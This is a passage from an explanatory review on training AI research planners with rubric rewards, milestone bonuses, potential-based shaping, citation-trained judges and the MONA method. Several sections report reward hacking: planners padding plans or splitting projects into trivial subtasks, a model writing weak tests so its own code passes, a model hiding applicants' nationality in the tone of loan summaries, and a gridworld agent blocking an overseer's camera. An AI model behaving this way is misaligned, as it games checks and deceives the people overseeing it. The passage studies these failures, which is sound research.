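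In the paper's best-known result, three language models judged plans written by three versions of a different, 1.7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on PaperGym data won 58.1% of the time. The version trained on RubricHub Science, an existing set of science questions with criteria, won 28.2%, and the version without extra training won 13.7%. These figures are good evidence that PaperGym's data is better than RubricHub's, at least according to model judges. They don't show that rubric rewards work, because both trained versions had completed only the first stage of training.

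A separate comparison in the paper does test the reward, and its results are less encouraging:

| Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | First stage only | With rubric rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Quality of execution (clarity, feasibility and structure) | 71.9% | 66.3% |

The rubric reward made the plans more original but harder to carry out. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Nearly two-thirds of their criteria concern the method rather than the experiments, so training rewarded inventiveness most. The planner also learned to write longer answers that matched more criteria, and the added complexity made the plans worse in other respects. Unlike those in the earlier study, these plans still beat the untrained model's on execution, but the untrained model's plans set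 a low standard. The reward again pushed plans towards covering more and being less practical when the dataset, model and judges were different.

### Criteria that change during training

One response to over-optimisation is to rewrite the criteria as the planner learns to exploit them. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu* for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes cited reports. The model learned to answer research questions from existing sources, not to plan new experiments, but the method could apply to plans.

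For each question, a model searches for relevant documents and then writes an initial set of criteria. At every training step, the same model reads the group's new reports, including their search results, and adds positive criteria that reward strengths the list doesn't yet cover and negative criteria that penalise bad habits. For example, if reports copy long passages from their sources to make their citations look accurate, a new criterion can take marks off for copying.

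The list would soon become too long, so the system prunes it. It deletes any added criterion on which all the reports in a group score the same, ranks the others by how much the scores vary, and keeps only the top ones. Suppose all eight mixture plans specify equal compute and four of them include a second random seed. The system deletes the equal-compute criterion, which can't affect GRPO's comparison, and keeps the one for a second seed because its scores vary as much as possible.

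Without the changing criteria, the model's average score on three tests was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. The reward as a whole had a larger effect. Training with both kinds of criteria raised the average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. The method also worked without a stronger grader. When the planner's own starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and applied the criteria, 1,000 training steps produced a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did so. However, Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training didn't always mean better test results.

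For research plans, the searches might be more valuable than the rewriting. A model that looked up work on data mixtures could find that 1-million-parameter trial models rank mixtures unreliably, and add a criterion that catches the poor plan. Rewriting alone would help only with faults the model can recognise. The grader that mistook complicated plans for efficient ones probably wouldn't write a criterion against them.

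Pruning could also remove an important criterion. If none of the eight plans covers what to do when a filter changes, a criterion about this gives every plan the same score, and the system deletes it. The deletion does no harm at that step, but the first later plan to cover the point would get no credit for it unless the model wrote the criterion again.

### Criteria for a good split

None of the ten published criteria in the example about software tools concerns the order of the work or what one person hands to another. This is probably typical, because papers describe a finished method and seldom record how their authors divided the work or what they abandoned. A lab that wanted to reward decomposition would have to add criteria of its own. Four possible ones follow from the definition used here:

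| Part of the split | Criterion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each subtask lists what it needs and names the subtask that supplies it | A need that the planner overlooked, such as the token counts |
| Deliverable | Each subtask ends in a named output that the next executor can use without asking the planner | An output in the right form that is worthless, such as scores from models that are too small |
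| Check | Each subtask has a test that it could fail, with the pass mark fixed in advance | A test of the wrong thing |
| Dependencies | The plan states which subtasks must wait, which can run together and which to repeat after a change | A problem that only the work reveals, such as duplicates that make all mixtures look alike |

The mixture plan with 1-million-parameter trial models could satisfy all four, because it differs from the good plan only in the size of those models. Even its check on the trial runs might succeed, because two tiny models trained on the same mixture can agree closely with each other and still rank the mixtures differently from 1-billion-parameter models. To distinguish the plans, a grader would need a criterion about the subject, such as "the plan tests whether the trial models rank mixtures as the full-size model does". A paper on data mixtures could supply one.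 Criteria about structure would therefore have to be used alongside criteria from papers rather than replace them.

They would also be easy to exploit. A planner could put the headings "inputs" and "check" under every subtask and fill them with plausible text, or split 75 trial runs into 75 assignments. The 750-word limit would discourage the second trick, since it leaves ten words for each assignment, but it would also make a project that needs 20 subtasks hard to specify.

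For the first two criteria, a lab could partly replace the grader's opinion with a test. It could give one subtask to a model that hasn't seen the rest of the plan and have it list the questions it would need answered before starting. Those questions should reveal missing inputs and unclear outputs. The test takes minutes and doesn't require running the experiment, but it can't show whether the experiment is worth running.

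### Would the plans have worked?

The main objection is that nobody carried out the plans. The experts in the study by Goel and colleagues only predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better results. A plan can impress an experienced reader and still fail for a reason that appears only in the data, such as a difference between mixtures that is smaller than the noise.

Goel and colleagues agree that carrying out a plan would be the ideal test, but say this isn't practical for most open-ended questions. Even in machine learning, where a computer can run the whole study, they note that current agents struggle to carry out plans. Researchers also find many faults in plans before starting work. Goel and colleagues think the grader's scores can be imperfect "so long as they are directionally correct", meaning better plans tend to score higher.

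This is a reasonable defence against random errors. If the grader sometimes scores the worse of two plans higher at random, its mistakes mostly cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons. The experts confirmed that training had improved the plans on requirements and soundness, but it had made them worse on cost, and more training with the same grader would have made them worse still. The defence therefore fails for feasibility, one of the qualities that matter most when a planner has to divide a limited budget among several executors.

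A lab could test the rest of the claim by having executors carry out high-scoring and low-scoring plans for the same goals. If the success rates were 40% and 30%, as in the earlier example, the lab would need to run about 350 plans of each kind, so it would have to choose short projects. This would still take far less work than training on outcomes, because the lab would run projects only to validate a grader, not to score every plan the planner writes.

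## Rewarding milestones, predicted results and expert approval

A checklist marks a plan before anyone starts work, so it can't take account of what the work then turns up. A lab could also reward the planner during the project, most simply by paying a bonus whenever an executor finishes a subtask. Suppose a successful confirming run earns 1 and each finished subtask earns 0.1:

| Plan | Bonuses | Final reward | Total |
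|---|---|---|---|
| Four real subtasks, and the project succeeds | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Four real subtasks, but the project fails | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Twenty trivial subtasks, and the project fails | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A planner rewarded for each finished subtask gets the most reward by splitting the project into trivial ones, such as "open the data folder" and "count the files". Moonshot limited this problem in Kimi's training by phasing out its bonus for finished subtasks.

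The problem is older than language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version with numbers. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a rider who keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

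### Bonuses that cancel out

The solution is to charge for lost progress as well as paying for gains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form, now known as potential-based shaping. It assigns each state a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising that state is, and adds this bonus to the reward for each step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

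Here $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. In a research project, the state is everything the executors have done and found so far. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. On the bicycle, a move towards the goal now earns 3 and a move away loses 3, so a rider who goes back and forth uses two moves and gains nothing.

Now suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and that the potential of the mixture project is simply the share of its subtasks that are complete. The potential has to return to zero when the project ends:

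| Point in the project | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | |
| Filters built | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Trial runs finished | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Trend fitted | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Project over | 0 | −0.75 |

The bonuses add up to zero. If the planner splits the same project into twenty subtasks, it collects 0.05 nineteen times and then loses 0.95, which is zero again. This works for any potential, because each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

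$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Only the values at the start and the end are left in the total, so extra milestones add no reward. The deduction in the last row is essential. Without it, a planner whose compute budget ran out after the trend was fitted would keep 0.75, and it could learn to leave projects promising but unfinished.

Ng and his co-authors proved that such bonuses never change which policy is best, because they lower the long-run value of every option in a given state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the options keep their order. They also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

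If the bonuses cancel, they can help only by arriving early. Basic GRPO loses this benefit because it uses only each attempt's total score. All attempts at the same goal start from the same state, so the bonuses change every total by the same amount, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

A lab would therefore need an algorithm that credits each step separately. If the algorithm credits a step with all the rewards that follow, and $\gamma$ is 1, the step's credit is the final reward minus the potential just before the step. If the potential is the predicted chance of success, the lucky mixture plan in the earlier example would again get 0.65. Shaping by itself doesn't separate a good plan from a lucky one any better than the credit-assignment methods above.

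### How promising is a half-finished project?

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. An accurate guess reduces the experience the learner needs, but a wrong one has to be unlearned. The theorem guarantees that the best plan remains best, but not that training will find it within the number of projects a lab can afford.

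The ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the reward a perfect planner could still expect from there. As Klassen notes, no long-term value would then be left to learn. In simple tasks, a designer can come close. In one of the examples in the slides, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The suggested potential is

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

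where $n$ is the number of flags it has collected and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If $t$ is 20, the potential rises from −18 at the start to −10 after two flags. Counting flags works because the designer knows that every flag lies on the route and roughly how long the route is.

Counting subtasks doesn't work the same way for research. After the trial runs, half the subtasks are finished whether the trial models had 1 million parameters or 30 million. The two projects have different chances of success, but only a judge who knows how unreliable tiny models are would give them different potentials. Sometimes a failure makes a project more promising. If two runs on the same mixture give different results and the executor reports this, the project hasn't reached a milestone, but the planner now has a reason to use larger models.

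Some recent methods use a language model to produce the potential. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes code that identifies the current subtask and measures progress on it, and the method combines these measures into one potential for the whole task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to choose a subgoal and score how promising the current state is for reaching it. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy to pursue the subgoals but does not train the model that writes them.

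A lab that adapted the second design to train the planner would have to check how the score changes between subgoals. The score might reach 1 when a subgoal is complete and restart at 0 for the next one. Unless the algorithm subtracts that drop from the reward, each completed subgoal adds another point, and the planner again gets more reward for twenty trivial subgoals than for four real ones.

Even well-designed potential-based bonuses may not speed up training much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. They sped up learning only marginally, although the results depended less on the size of the bonuses than with simpler bonuses. Most successful work in robotics had used the simpler kind, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

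### Staged rewards and model size

In theory, feedback at every step should help a lot on long tasks. *h1* (2025) analyses a model that starts training with some chance of getting each step right. With a reward for each step, the model improves first on the early steps, because few attempts get further. As those steps become reliable, more attempts reach the later ones, so the model can improve on those too. The number of attempts needed for each update then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, which is as good as training on short tasks and gradually lengthening them.

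Partial credit mattered much less in an experiment on travel planning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for flights, hotels and other information and then write an itinerary. A program checked each itinerary against common-sense rules and the user's requirements, such as a budget. The models first learned from about 1,200 successful examples, which averaged nine tool calls, and then trained with GRPO on one of several rewards. One gave credit only for an itinerary that passed every check. Another also gave credit for the share of checks passed. A staged reward started with this partial credit and later gave credit only for complete success.

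| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Complete success only | With partial credit | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while a larger model does best with plain partial credit. But with 1,000 test questions, a difference of less than about four points could be due to chance. The only clear difference among the three rewards is at 7 billion parameters, where the staged reward did worse than partial credit. At every size, rewarding only complete success came within 3.3 points of the best result.

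This supports the optimistic view, at least for tasks of this length. Kimi K2.5, a far larger model without this training, succeeds less than 15% of the time. But the conditions were favourable, because the models had already seen successful examples and a program could check an itinerary immediately, without anyone taking the trip. Partial credit gave the model more information about the itinerary, but because it came at the end of the attempt, it didn't directly show which search had helped.

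The training's effect on other tasks depended on the reward. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training with partial credit, the reward that had worked best on travel tasks. An intermediate reward, which gave credit for passing all the checks of one kind, raised the score to 42.9%. A planner rewarded for detailed milestones in one field might become worse at planning in others.

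Milestones have also helped agents that operate websites. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their attempts. The team split each task into subgoals, had Gemini check whether the agent reached them, and used the checks as extra rewards. This training raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier result for an open model was 38.4%, from a method without these milestones, so most of the rise may come from training in general.

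The team didn't use exact potential-based shaping, which it considers rarely practical because nobody knows the true potentials. Not knowing them could slow learning, but shaping's guarantee holds for any potential. The experiment also trained the agent that pursues the subgoals, whereas a planner that wrote its own subgoals would have more opportunity to make them easy.

Chen and colleagues warn that if the rewards used in training and the tests used afterwards share an assumption about what counts as progress, both will show an improvement when there is none. A lab that counted finished trial runs in both training and testing would rate a planner highly for a project full of useless trials.

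### Training a judge on citations

A model that could predict the outcome of a research project would supply the missing potential and could also score a plan before work began. Past outcomes to train it on are hard to find. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the outcome, which exist for millions of papers.

The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In tests, the model judged each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

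| Test | 4 billion parameters, before and after | 30 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers like those in training | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from the following year | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |

The larger judge did about as well as GPT-5.4, which did not have this training and scored 81.6% on the first test. Judges trained only on computer science papers also improved on mathematics and physics.

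Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, it writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. For example, from a paper on whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its existing abilities, it proposed a bonus for promising attempts that depart from the model's usual reasoning. The judge compares every idea in a group with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

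$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

where $G$ is the number of ideas and $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. Comparing ideas avoids the need for an absolute scale of quality.

Three other language models then voted on whether the trained or the untrained version had proposed the idea with more potential impact. The trained version won 76.5% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model and 81.5% for the 30-billion-parameter model. When the team trained the larger model with an ordinary Qwen model as the judge, it still won 73.0% of the time, so learning from citations accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points by which the larger model's win rate exceeded 50%. The rest came from training against a language model's opinion, which other language models may share.

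The team acknowledges that nobody carried out the ideas, so the win rates don't show that the ideas work. The skill involved is also coming up with ideas, not splitting them into subtasks. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts couldn't tell the good and poor mixture plans apart, because the plans differ only in the size of the trial models and would have the same title and almost the same abstract.

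### Do citations measure good research?

Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect research quality less than they reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, journal prestige and networks of contacts. Tong and colleagues partly answer this with tests that matched papers by author and institution, or by topic. Training still improved the two judges by 8 to 12 points. The judges must therefore have learned to recognize something other than famous names, though it could be what makes a paper easy to cite.

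In a narrower comparison with less encouraging results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 38 papers after reading their core ideas. All the papers were on reinforcement learning methods for improving mathematics, coding and reasoning in language models. The rankings barely predicted how quickly the papers gathered citations, even when the prompt said that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. The researchers themselves consider citation speed a flawed measure, so the poor results could be due to either the models or the measure.

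Several differences could explain the contrast with Scientific Judge. The models tested on the 38 papers had no special training, and those papers were much more alike. All 38 also had at least 20 citations, while Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large gap in citations. A research planner faces the harder task of comparing similar options, because all its plans are for the same goal.

### Forecasting experiment results

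Experiment records are a more direct source than citations. Zou and colleagues trained a verifier on the history of code repositories, and it ranked up to 83% of pairs of ideas correctly. A similar model trained on past research projects could score a plan in seconds.

Such high accuracy is possible only if the plan largely determines the result. In the earlier example of splits that succeed 40% and 30% of the time, the better split alone succeeds in 28% of pairs and the worse split alone in 18%. A forecaster that always identified the better split would pick the winner in 61% of the pairs with different results (28 out of 46). To do better, it would have to predict chance events or the executors' mistakes.

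A forecaster with 61% accuracy could still be a perfect judge of plans, while an accuracy of 83% might come largely from easy comparisons. A lab should therefore test a forecaster on several plans for the same goal, running each plan more than once. It would also need to keep testing during training, because training will push the planner toward plans that the forecaster overrates.

### Choosing the next direction

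Projects also require judgement when results come in. Trehan and Chopra tested this with 80 choices based on 19 recent machine-learning papers. A model reads a project's goal, the hypotheses the researchers tested and the main results, then chooses between two directions for further work. The researchers recommended one of them, and the other comes from a similar paper.

One team had built an AI agent that searches biomedical papers, and next wanted to give it the tools that scientists use, such as following citations from paper to paper. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions. Both options are sensible, and the benchmark uses the team's choice as a point of comparison, not as the right answer.

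Eight models made each choice twice, once with the two directions in each order. Depending on the model, they picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining cases, the choice changed with the order. A rule that always picked the direction worded more like the project description would have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any model did.

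Ten people tried 23 of the choices, seeing each in only one order, and agreed with the authors 61% of the time. With one order per choice, the models would have agreed between 54% and 76% of the time, but that range is for the full set of choices, so the comparison is rough. It doesn't show that the models were clearly worse than these participants. The participants' 61% agreement rate does suggest that authors' recommendations would be a noisy reward, because informed people often prefer something else.

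The models' choices often differed from the authors' in the same way. In 24 of the 80 choices, at least four models consistently chose the alternative. When the alternative was a different kind of work, they often chose larger scale or wider application. In the mixture project, a planner with this preference might try the winning mixture on a larger model when a second random seed would be more useful. If the grader were another language model, it might have the same preference and reward that decision.

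### Rewarding approval and ignoring the outcome

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever the final reward favours. That is a disadvantage if the planner can cheat to get the final reward, because cheating remains the best policy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose leaving later results out of the reward altogether. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, either a person or a model, judges each step by how much it seems to improve the project's prospects, and training doesn't pass any later reward back to that step. The two methods maximise different things when the model takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$:

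$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The ordinary sum is shown without discounting.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward for bad behaviour through several steps that wouldn't work separately. For example, a research planner could write a weak check for the trial runs, then earn a reward when worthless runs pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the weak check credit for that later reward, making the planner more likely to write another. MONA gives the check no credit for the later pass, so the planner has a reason to write a weak one only if the overseer approves of it.

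Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the one closest to research planning, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods used the same scores, so the overseer didn't need to spot the trick. The team had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often models would cheat in practice.

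In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

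The third was a simple grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The agent was more likely to learn this trick when training took more future steps into account. But when the approval was less accurate, training had to take more of them into account for the agent to do the task at all.

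### What the overseer can foresee

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried calculating approval by passing the summary to a frozen model and checking whether its decision was correct. The hidden signals returned because the frozen model responded to them too. A lab therefore loses MONA's protection if it scores a research plan by having executors finish the project several times, which is the standard way to estimate how much a step helped. A forecaster could also bring back part of the problem if it predicts a high score for a trick it fails to detect.

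MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A research planner that writes its whole plan at once takes only one step, so using MONA is the same as grading the plan. The overseer can then approve a plan that is persuasive but bad. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For the mixture project, the overseer might approve the filters, the trial design and the fitting method separately.

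The main drawback is that the planner learns only what the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought the move was a blunder, so a program trained on their approval would be unlikely to have learned it. Judging a plan is easier than writing one, so the planner can still become better at planning than its overseer. But if the overseer believes that 1-million-parameter trial models are good enough, the planner will keep using them, however many confirming runs fail, until the overseer stops believing this.

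Expert attention is also scarce. At the pace of the experts in Goel and colleagues' study, judging all the plans in the main training run would take one person about 19,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. A lab would have to use a model to judge most plans, and the planner could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still catch most cheating by monitoring. They also describe a compromise that counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the mixture project, a lab could reward agreement between two trial runs on the same mixture, which it could check within days, and have an expert judge the remaining prospects. The planner would learn from experience to recognize when its trial runs were too noisy. But only the confirming run would show whether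 small and large models ranked the mixtures differently, so the planner would still depend on the expert to foresee that problem.
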